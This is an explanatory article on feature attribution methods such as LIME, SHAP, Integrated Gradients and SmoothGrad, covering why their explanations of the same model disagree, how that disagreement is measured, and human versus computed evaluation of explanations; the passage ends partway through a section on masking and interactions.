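# Why explanation methods disagree about the same AI model, and whether machines or people should judge explanations

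## What feature attributions are and how the common methods compute them

A feature attribution is an explanation that gives each input of a machine learning model a number for its contribution to one prediction. Data scientists use attributions in fields such as finance, medicine and law to explain models too complicated to read directly. They can choose from many methods, which often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) report a case, described to them by a data scientist in an interview, in which a model refused a loan. One explanation gave the feature "bankruptcy" a large positive contribution, which made it a main reason for the refusal. Another explanation, for the same model and applicant, gave bankruptcy a negative contribution, which meant that it counted against refusal and the main reason lay elsewhere in the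 application. The data scientist was willing to trust the prediction based on one explanation but not the other.

Cases like this raise two questions. Why do methods that examine the same model and input disagree? And should explanations be judged by a computation on the model's behaviour or by the people who have to use them?

### Models, features and explanations

A model here is a function $f$ learned from data. It takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$, the prediction. Each $x_i$ is a feature. In a loan application, the features might be income, debt and past bankruptcy, and the prediction might be a score for refusing the loan. In an image the features are pixels, and in a text they are words. If a model sorts inputs into several classes, $f(x)$ is its score for one of them.

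Some models need no separate explanation. A lender can read a scorecard with five weights line by line. As Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, "The best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". Nobody can read a large neural network or an ensemble of a thousand decision trees this way. A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not built to explain itself. It can be, for example, a similar past case or a list of changes that would have reversed the decision, but it is usually an attribution. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods and found that feature importance was the most common type of explanation. An attribution is a list $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$ with one entry per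 feature. In most methods, a positive $\phi_i$ means that feature $i$ raised the prediction, and a negative $\phi_i$ means that the feature lowered it.

Explanations can also be local, covering a single prediction, or global, covering the model as a whole. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, use a rejected loan application as their example of the local case. Somebody checking the lender's model for bias would want a global explanation. Analysts can build a global explanation by collecting many local attributions, but the methods below all start from one prediction.

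### Methods that need only the model's outputs

The most direct way to find out what a feature contributes is to remove it and see how the model's output changes. Most models cannot run with a gap in the input, so a method has to put something in the missing feature's place. The rule it uses to do this is called masking. *Explaining by Removing*, a 2020 paper that brings many such methods under one scheme, describes each method by three choices: how it removes features, which model output it examines, and how it condenses the resulting differences into one score per feature.

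**Removing a single feature** is the simplest version. The attribution is

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{[x_i = b_i]})$$

where $x_{[x_i = b_i]}$ is the input with feature $i$ set to a stand-in value $b_i$ and everything else left alone. One runs the model on the full input, replaces one feature, runs the model again, subtracts, puts the feature back and moves on to the next. The idea became familiar in image recognition through *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which describes covering up portions of an image to see which parts of the scene the classifier depends on. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use zero as the stand-in and remove one feature at a time. They also show that the result on images depends heavily on the size of the grey patch: only the larger patches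 picked out the main subject of the picture.

Removing features one at a time can miss features that matter. Suppose that either a bankruptcy or an unpaid court judgment is enough by itself to get an application rejected, and an applicant has both. Removing one leaves the score unchanged because the other is still there, so both features get an attribution of zero.

**Shapley values** avoid this by considering features in every combination. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are visible and masking has replaced the rest. A feature's Shapley value is its average added contribution over all orders in which one could reveal the features:

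$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds when the features in $S$ are already visible, and the fraction in front is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

An invented example shows how the formula works. A lender's model uses only bankruptcy and debt. Its refusal score is 0.2 with both hidden, 0.3 with only debt visible, 0.5 with only bankruptcy visible, and 0.9 with both visible. Bankruptcy adds 0.3 if it is revealed first and 0.6 if it is revealed after debt, so its Shapley value is the mean, 0.45. Debt adds 0.1 if it is revealed first and 0.4 if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The two values sum to 0.7, the difference between the score with both features visible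 and the score with both hidden.

That last property, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, is one of three they require of an attribution. It means that the attributions and the starting value must add up to the prediction. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall. They prove that among attributions of this additive form, only Shapley values have all three properties. The proof assumes a given masking rule, so two people who mask differently have different functions $v$ and may well get different Shapley values, each unique for its own $v$. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's expected output given the visible features. To make the computation manageable, they suggest treating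 features as independent, so that a program can fill in the hidden ones with values from other cases in the data.

Cost is the other difficulty. There are $2^d$ combinations, which is already more than a million for twenty features.

**LIME**, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also hides many combinations of features, but it fits a simple model to the results instead of averaging differences. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows for a text:

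1. Represent the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. For an image, use patches of similar neighbouring pixels instead of words.
2. Make a few thousand altered copies by switching random subsets of the ones to zero, which deletes those words or greys out those patches.
3. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$.
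5. Select at most $K$ words and fit a weighted linear model to the recorded outputs. Its coefficients are the attributions.

In symbols, with $z'$ for the zeros and ones of an altered copy, $z$ for the copy itself and $g$ for the linear model, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity that rules out any $g$ with more than $K$ words. The paper's best-known example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 percent accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from the message headers that have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure alone would not have revealed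 this.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways the method can fail. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear approximation will describe it well. The chosen representation also cannot capture some behaviour. For example, hiding patches of a photograph will not reveal that a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro".

**KernelSHAP** joins the two approaches. Lundberg and Lee noticed that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the distance-based weight with

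$$\pi(z') = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(d-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of visible features. With four features, a combination that shows one or three of them gets weight 0.25 and a combination that shows two gets 0.125. The weight is infinite when everything is visible or everything is hidden, which forces the fitted model to match the output exactly in both cases. In the invented loan case the fit must therefore start at 0.2 and end at 0.9, so the two coefficients have to sum to 0.7. The single-feature combinations would by themselves call for 0.3 and 0.1. That leaves 0.3 over, least squares splits it evenly, and the coefficients come out at 0.45 and 0.25, the Shapley values again. LIME's own weights, which its designers picked by rule of thumb, do not in general produce this result. In practice KernelSHAP runs on a sample of the combinations and so returns an estimate.

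None of these four methods requires knowledge of the model's internals. An auditor who can submit inputs and read the scores can use them on a neural network, a tree ensemble or a supplier's proprietary system. However, masking with values from other cases also requires a set of those cases.

### Methods that need gradients

Neural networks allow a shortcut because their output varies smoothly enough with the input for software to compute the output's slope with respect to every feature at once, in a single backward pass through the network. The list of slopes is called the gradient. Getting it requires access to the network itself or to a service that returns gradients. Tree ensembles have no useful gradient because their output changes in steps.

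The **plain gradient** takes the slope as the attribution:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, justify this as a linear approximation. In a linear model the weights show which inputs matter, and close to any one image a deep network behaves roughly like a linear model whose weights are the gradient. They ignore the sign of each slope, so their maps show where the network is sensitive but not in which direction. A slope describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, which is not quite what most people mean by the input's contribution. Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model that forecasts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The gradient is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, however much the person has put into each.

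**Gradient×Input** multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the capital forecast this gives $1.05x_1$ and $10x_2$, the two terms that make up the total. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that the multiplication always gives a feature whose value is zero an attribution of zero. If the image format codes black as 0, the attribution for a correctly recognised black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball.

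Both methods look at the slope in one place only, and the slope there can mislead. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature example in which the output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the feature is responsible for the whole of the output. Their remedy, **Integrated Gradients**, starts from a baseline $x'$, the reference input against which a method measures a feature's contribution, and averages the slope along the straight line from there to the actual input:

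$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

To compute it, one picks a baseline, takes the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average for each feature by that feature's distance from its baseline value. With a baseline of 0 in the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the true value. The exact attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property the researchers call completeness, so the user can check the total and add more points if it is off.

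The baseline should represent an absence of information, and the original Integrated Gradients paper recommends one for which the model's score is close to zero. A black image often works for image models, but a loan application has no equivalent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several common options, including a baseline of all zeros, the population average and randomly drawn real cases. The original paper also argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method of its kind to satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) cites later counterexamples to that argument and proves four replacement results, each showing that Integrated Gradients is the only method in a stated class that meets a particular set of requirements.

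**SmoothGrad** addresses a different weakness of the plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues moved an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the slopes for a single pixel swung widely along the way, while the classification stayed correct throughout. A slope at one exact point may therefore be little more than noise. Their method adds random noise to the input many times, takes the gradient each time and averages:

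$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_k)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The SmoothGrad paper recommends noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values and reports little change beyond 50 samples. Some later descriptions, including Sarpong and Commey's formula, average the absolute values of the slopes instead, which discards the sign. Anyone comparing SmoothGrad results needs to know which version produced them.

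Every method leaves some settings to the person who runs it:

| Method | Access it needs | What the user chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a single feature | Outputs | Stand-in value; patch size for images |
| Shapley values | Outputs, usually some data | Masking rule |
| LIME | Outputs | Masking rule, distance measure, kernel width σ, number of features K, number of copies |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs, usually some data | Masking rule, number of combinations sampled |
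| Plain gradient | Gradient at the input | Whether to keep the sign |
| Gradient×Input | Gradient at the input | Nothing explicit, but the coding of zero matters |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients along a line | Baseline, number of points |
| SmoothGrad | Gradients at noisy copies | Noise level, number of samples, whether to keep the sign |

### Three kinds of evaluation

Smilkov and colleagues chose their recommended noise level by eye. They had no correct answer to compare with, so they went through a random sample of 200 images and judged whether the highlighted pixels fell on the object. They were judging plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, whether or not it is right about the model. Faithfulness, which Nauta and colleagues call correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Researchers disagree about whether people can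 judge faithfulness by looking. Judging by looking is common, however. In Nauta and colleagues' review, a third of the papers supported their method only with selected examples, and only a fifth reported a study with users.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to replace this standard, which they called "you'll know it when you see it." Their 2017 paper divides proper evaluation into three kinds.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in a real task with the people who normally do it. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it, and the experimenter counts errors caught or new facts found. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations written by other humans help with the same task. Application-grounded evaluation gives the most direct evidence but is also the most expensive. It is rare in research on language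 models, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021).

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on simplified tasks, so lay participants can stand in for experts. The experimenter might show participants two explanations and ask which is better. In forward simulation, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would change it.

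In functionally-grounded evaluation, a program scores the explanation, without involving people, by a formal stand-in for quality, such as how few features the explanation uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the stand-in, though they also allow it for immature methods and where human experiments would be unethical.

In the dispute over who should judge explanations, functionally-grounded evaluation corresponds to the machine-centric side, which scores explanations by computation alone, usually from the model's behaviour. Application-grounded and human-grounded evaluation together make up the human-centric side. The match is imperfect because Doshi-Velez and Kim meant their computed scores as substitutes for human understanding, and their examples are about sparsity and simple model classes. Later authors moved the term towards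 faithfulness. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, for example, describes functionally-grounded evaluation as a check on how well the explanation reflects the model. A short explanation can be quite wrong about the model, so a good score in the older sense is no evidence of a good score in the newer one. Human-centric evaluation varies just as widely, from asking people which of two explanations they prefer to forward simulation, which checks people's predictions against the model's actual output.

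## How disagreement between explanations is defined and how often it occurs

A LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are different kinds of number, so two explanations can give a feature such as bankruptcy different values without contradicting each other. To find out what data scientists treat as a contradiction, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 of them at three American technology and finance companies. All 25 used LIME, gradient methods or SHAP (the family of Shapley value methods that includes KernelSHAP) in their daily work. Twenty-two said they almost always run several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84 percent) had often seen the results disagree.

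Of the 25 participants, 24 thought that raw importance values are not comparable across methods. They instead compared the parts of an explanation that they would act on. For 21 of them, the most important part was the set of top features, usually the first five to ten, and they saw a disagreement when two methods produced different sets. Nineteen checked whether the signs matched, and 18 checked whether the top features came in the same order. Sixteen also compared particular features, such as whether salary counted for more than credit score in a loan decision.

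The researchers recruited through the companies' mailing lists for explainable machine learning, so the 84 percent figure comes from people who habitually compare methods. Someone who uses only one method cannot notice a disagreement.

### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Four of them look only at the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign when picking them. If $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two sets of top features, then

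$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$$

The next three measures also divide by $k$, but they count a shared feature only if it meets a further condition. Rank agreement requires the feature to have the same position in both lists, sign agreement requires the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both.

The last two measures work on any set of $m$ features that the user cares about, which may be all of them. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient, which without ties is

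$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s ranks in the two explanations. It is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

Here is an invented pair of explanations for one refused loan, with a plus sign for features that pushed towards refusal:

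| Rank | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bankruptcy (+) | Bankruptcy (−) |
| 2 | Debt (+) | Debt (+) |
| 3 | Income (−) | Years in job (−) |
| 4 | Loan amount (+) | Income (−) |
| 5 | Years in job (−) | Loan amount (+) |
| 6 | Credit history (−) | Credit history (−) |

With $k = 4$, the two top-four lists share bankruptcy, debt and income, so feature agreement is 3/4, or 0.75. Bankruptcy and debt hold the same positions in both lists, so rank agreement is 0.5. Debt and income each have the same sign in both, so sign agreement is also 0.5. Only debt matches in both position and sign, so signed rank agreement is 0.25.

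Rank correlation across all six features is much higher, at 0.83, if we again rank them by size alone. Krishna and colleagues count a rank correlation as a non-trivial disagreement only when it is below 0.5, so by that measure the two methods agree. But they contradict each other about whether the bankruptcy counted for or against the applicant. One of the interviewed data scientists complained about this kind of conflict, which a study that reports only rank correlations can miss.

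Rank agreement can mislead in the opposite direction, by understating how similar two lists are. Suppose one method's list of eleven features matches the other's except for a new feature at the top, which pushes the rest down one place and the last one off the list. The lists share ten of their eleven features, but no feature keeps its position, so rank agreement is zero. In an appendix, Krishna and colleagues try a softer version in which a shared feature loses credit in proportion to how far apart its two ranks are. The two lists score 0.83 on this version. It also showed more agreement than the strict version in their own data.

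### Results on tables, text and images

In the journal version of the paper, which *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published in 2024, Krishna and colleagues cover six predictive models and four datasets:

| Data | Prediction | Models | What receives an attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 4,937 criminal defendants | High or low risk of reoffending | Logistic regression, neural network, random forest, gradient-boosted trees | 7 features |
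| German Credit, 1,000 loan applicants | High or low risk of default | The same four types | 20 features |
| AG News, 127,600 sentences | Topic of the article | LSTM, a recurrent neural network | Words |
| ImageNet | Which of 1,000 objects a photograph shows | ResNet-18, an image network | Regions or pixels |

The researchers compared six methods, or 15 pairs: LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used only LIME and KernelSHAP on the tree models. For methods that rely on sampling, they used either enough samples that adding more hardly changed the explanation, or far more than earlier papers recommend. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain much of the disagreement they found.

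On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods (10 of 15 in an earlier version of the paper) had a negative rank correlation for at least several defendants. For those defendants, features that one method ranked high tended to rank low in the other. Average feature agreement looked better, but it compared the top five of only seven features. Any two such lists must share at least three features, and two random lists would score 0.71 on average, so a fairly high score is weak evidence that the methods agree on COMPAS.

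The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input with Integrated Gradients, across models and measures. Methods from different pairs agreed consistently less, which later theory explains by how the methods approximate the model. Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression. Methods sometimes disagreed more on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest this might be because German Credit has more features. Their follow-up with two larger tabular datasets, one with 128 features, only weakly supports this. They found no drastic change overall, although at 128 features LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods.

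Disagreement was worse on text. The researchers looked at the top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical sentence, and found rank agreement under 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This is partly because the measure is so strict that a small shift in a long list can eliminate every match. But agreement was also low on less strict measures. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273, and KernelSHAP's averaged 0.113. Even the plain gradient and Gradient×Input, which Krishna and colleagues single out for better agreement, had a feature agreement of only 0.61.

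On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 and agreed on the sign of 92 percent of the top features, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of 0.001. The two pairs also differed in their unit of analysis. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions of the picture, taken from a dataset in which people had outlined the objects, while the gradient methods scored single pixels.

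How much two explanations agree depends on whether they are compared by pixel or by region. In an invented image with four object pixels and four background pixels, one method scores the object pixels 8, 5, 7 and 6 and the background pixels 4, 1, 3 and 2. Another scores them 5, 8, 6 and 7, and 1, 4, 2 and 3. The two orders are exact opposites within each region, and the rank correlation across all eight pixels is 0.52. When the scores are added up by region, both methods give the object 26 and the background 10, so they agree perfectly. Summing hides differences about where inside a region the importance lies. Those differences matter to a radiologist who wants to know which edge of a shadow was important, but not to someone who only wants to know whether the network relied on a dog or the grass around it. Coarse units also make agreement by chance more likely, because two methods that rank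 two regions at random will agree half the time.

The experiment does not isolate this effect, because Krishna and colleagues did not run LIME on pixels or sum gradients by region. LIME and KernelSHAP are also closely related, but that alone does not explain the 0.90, because they agreed less on tables and text.

Sarpong and Commey say that one of the first things to check when two methods disagree is whether both explain the same output number at the same level of detail. They also argue that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share such things as a baseline and a masking rule. A comparison of the plain gradient with KernelSHAP fails this condition. The two compute different quantities, so there was little reason to expect them to match. This is a fair objection to treating the results as proof that one method in each pair is wrong. The objection matters less to a lender who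 needs a reason for a refusal and could have run either method to get one. For the lender, the measured disagreement estimates how much the stated reason depends on the choice of software.

### How people choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between explanations that disagree. They recruited 13 university researchers and 12 industry practitioners. Twelve of the 25 had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS neural network, drawn as bar charts of all seven features. For each pair, they rated how far the explanations agreed. If they saw any disagreement, they said which explanation they would rely on or answered "it depends".

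Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68 percent of cases. That figure can't be used to estimate how common disagreement is, because the researchers picked the cases. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of how they picked them. According to the main text, they chose cases with high disagreement, but according to an appendix, they chose the cases with the highest rank correlation, which would be those with the least disagreement.

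When participants saw a conflict, they answered "it depends" 38 percent of the time. They chose KernelSHAP most often, in 66.7 percent of the conflicts that involved it, and Gradient×Input least often, in 7.0 percent. They gave three main reasons. In 33 percent of cases they cited a method's theory or publication date, such as a newer paper's claim to improve on an older method. In 32 percent they chose the explanation that better fitted their intuition, and in 23 percent they said that LIME and SHAP are the right tools for tabular data. Participants from industry cited theory more often than academics did (42 percent against 25), and academics cited intuition more often (40 percent against 26), but each group had only about a dozen people, so the differences may not mean much.

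None of these reasons is evidence about the network being explained. The theory behind KernelSHAP is the same whether or not the method describes this model well. People who rely on intuition are judging plausibility, and they could reject the more useful explanation. If a network had learned to ignore prior convictions and score people by race, an accurate explanation would look wrong to anyone who expected convictions to matter. One participant came close to this point, remarking that Gradient×Input gave weight only to age and race and that this could be a sign of biased data.

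The participants had little information beyond the two charts. The researchers gave them short descriptions of the methods and links to the papers, but no way to query the network. One participant asked to see the feature values and the model's final prediction. The study therefore shows what people rely on when they have two charts and can't test either. It doesn't show whether they would use a good test if they had one.

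The paper's most quoted figure, that 86 percent have no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations, is based on 14 people. Nineteen participants answered a question about their daily work, and 14 of them said they encounter disagreements. Of those 14, seven settle them by personal preference or rules of thumb, five do not know how to settle them or do not try, and two use another metric, such as a measure of fidelity. The 86 percent is the first two groups combined, or 12 of 14. Even in a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share from about 60 to 96 percent, and these participants were volunteers from explainability mailing lists.

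### A credit-risk audit

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built a model that predicts loan defaults from a public set of 32,581 applications. Rather than choose one explanation method, they used SHAP on 100 applicants and LIME on 50, and ranked the features by average importance. These are global rankings, so they do not show a conflict about any one applicant.

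LIME and SHAP shared eight of their top ten features, compared with about six expected for two random lists of ten drawn from the data's 17 columns. Of the 28 pairs among the eight shared features, the two methods put 20 in the same order and 8 in opposite orders, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.43 (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders). With so few features, that correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance. The top three lists shared only one feature, the size of the loan relative to income, which SHAP ranked first and LIME ranked third. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, was eleventh in the SHAP ranking.

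The rankings might also look different if they ranked whole questions instead of columns. Home ownership was a single question with several possible answers, and the researchers gave each answer, such as renting or owning, its own column, as is usual. A method can then spread the question's importance over several columns or concentrate it in one.

Pratama and Tseng's system rescaled the LIME and SHAP scores, averaged them, and passed the top four features to a language model that wrote a rationale for the loan officer. They had expected averaging to cancel out each method's quirks. After seeing the rankings, they concluded that the average does not represent a consensus, because when the methods disagree on order, the result depends on how the scores are rescaled. They would rather combine the lists as sets, keeping either the features that both methods select or every feature that at least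 one selects. This at least relies on the choice of features, on which LIME and SHAP agreed.

### Measurements on language models

The text model that Krishna and colleagues tested was small by current standards, and later figures for large language models are mixed. The most favourable comes from *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025), which reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on Banking77, a collection of customers' questions to a bank. Both methods highlighted words closely tied to the correct category. Short questions with one or two telling words probably make agreement easy. The figure is a Pearson correlation, which compares scores rather than ranks, so a few large scores can keep it high even when the two methods rank the remaining words differently.

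*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses feature attributions to measure how consistent a language model's written explanation is with its answer. The researchers ranked the same explanations with LIME and with a version of Integrated Gradients, over 10,880 examples from a dataset of commonsense questions. The two methods picked the same best explanation only about 20 percent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 percent. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but if there were five candidates to rank, two random orderings would be expected to produce the same figures. Training models to be more consistent as measured by one method also did not make them more consistent as measured by the other.

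Similar problems arise for methods that explain a language model through its internal components instead of its input words. Researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for some behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Their main tool is activation patching, a form of masking carried out inside the model. Researchers run the model on a prompt, replace one component's activity with its activity on a contrasting prompt, and measure how much the output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that different replacements can yield different circuits for the same model and task. According to *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a circuit can also depend strongly on the dataset, the way the task is scored and the choice of contrasting prompt.

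Researchers who study circuits often use faster, gradient-based approximations because activation patching is slow, and they can check these approximations against activation patching itself. *RelP* (2025) does this for two approximations on eight language models, measuring their quality by their correlation with activation patching. A low correlation counts as an error in the approximation, because the approximation is meant to reproduce the patching result. By contrast, neither LIME nor Integrated Gradients is meant to reproduce the other, so a low correlation between them does not show which one to fix.

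The agreement that Krishna and colleagues saw within the family of gradient methods also appears within families of methods for training data attribution, a related field that explains a model's output by the training examples that influenced it. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 such methods for language models and finds high agreement within each of four families, such as methods that compare gradients or methods that compare overlapping words. Methods from different families were not reliable substitutes for one another.

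### Variation between runs and between models

All the disagreements so far are between different methods explaining the same model. A single method's explanations can also differ from one run to the next, or when the model changes. These differences are easy to confuse with disagreement between methods, but they have different remedies.

LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad all draw random samples, so two runs on the same input can give somewhat different attributions. Taking more samples reduces the difference. Fixing the random seed makes the runs match but does not make the estimate more accurate. Some methods, such as TreeSHAP, which computes exact Shapley values for tree models, do not vary between runs. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a study of models that predict alike, Thackshanaramana (March 2026) ran TreeSHAP ten times on the same input and got the same answer every time.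 Two different exact methods can still give different attributions, and more sampling would not remove that difference.

Thackshanaramana's study mainly examines how changing the model affects explanations. Thackshanaramana trained four kinds of tree ensemble and a logistic regression on each of 24 datasets, kept the cases in which all five models predicted the same class, and compared the models' Shapley values in pairs, making 93,510 comparisons. In 76.8 percent of comparisons, the two models differed in at least one of their top three features. Even a swap between third and fourth place was enough to count as a difference, and only 8.0 percent of comparisons showed no top-three feature in common. By a stricter standard, 35.4 percent had a rank correlation below 0.5.

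Tree models resembled each other more (mean correlation 0.68) than they resembled the logistic regression (0.42). Thackshanaramana took 200 people from an income dataset for whom a tree ensemble and the logistic regression made the same prediction. The tree ensemble's main features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while the logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would therefore find a warning sign only in the logistic regression.

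Both explanations could be right, since each describes a different model. The models in the study also agreed only on the class. They may have given it very different probabilities, in which case there is no reason to expect their attributions to match. Similarly, a record of past default was among the strongest features in Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression for loans but ranked sixteenth out of 17 in their combined model, probably because the lender's own loan grade already reflected it. However, the five models they combined agreed with each other more than SHAP agreed with LIME. Their top ten lists shared 8.6 features on average, with a Kendall correlation of 0.78.

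Thackshanaramana attributes the gap between tree and linear models to model type alone. The strongest evidence offered is an experiment with identical training data, in which two runs of the tree ensemble XGBoost with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, against 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks because XGBoost, with its default settings, uses every row and column for every tree, so a new seed should produce the same model. A comparison of separately trained neural networks is a better test, and there 34.4 percent of pairs fell below 0.5 even though both models were of the same type.

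The study also used different software for different types of model, with TreeSHAP for the trees and a sampled KernelSHAP for the logistic regression. When Thackshanaramana repeated the comparison on five datasets with LIME for every model, the gap between the two kinds of pairs shrank from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME fitting a linear model to everything, which smooths over the differences. But some of the original gap may have come from computing Shapley values in two different ways.

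Language models show the same sensitivity to small changes in the model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes a test of ten slightly altered variants of one model, which measured a word's importance as the average attention it received from the rest of the sentence. Word rankings from different variants had a mean correlation of 0.637. Neighbouring words often swapped ranks, which the paper attributes to overlapping information. In a phrase like "very good", both words convey how positive the sentence is, so each variant can divide the importance between them differently.

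## Why methods applied to one model give different answers

Much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues measured arises because the methods compute different quantities, so two exact calculations on the same model can rank its features differently. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) traces the differences among many attribution methods to two choices. The first is masking, the rule for what replaces absent features. The second is how much of an interaction to assign to each feature, where an interaction is the part of the output that depends on features jointly and cannot be split into separate effects. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) builds on this work and proves theorems about the size of the resulting disagreement.

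### Masking and interactions

As before, $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are visible, and $-S$ stands for the hidden ones. If a rule allows several stand-in values, the method averages the output over them. The three common rules are

$$v_{\text{base}}(S) = f(x_S, b_{-S}), \qquad v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{-S})], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$$

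Baseline masking inserts fixed reference values $b$. Marginal masking inserts values from randomly chosen cases, regardless of the visible features. Conditional masking inserts values only from cases that match the visible features.

Suppose a lender wants to hide how long a 19-year-old applicant has been in the same job. Baseline masking might insert the average, say eight years. Marginal masking inserts the figures of other applicants, including people with 30 years in one job. The model's training data included no 19-year-old with 30 years in a job, so its output for such an applicant is unreliable. Conditional masking inserts only figures typical of 19-year-olds. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it requires estimating how the features are related, which is hard when there are many. Conditional masking can also give an attribution to a feature that the model doesn't use. If the model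 uses only years in the job, revealing the applicant's age still changes the expected output, because age helps predict years in the job.

Interactions can be read off from $v$. For two features, the interaction is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the effect of each one alone:

$$\Delta(\{1,2\}) = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\emptyset)$$

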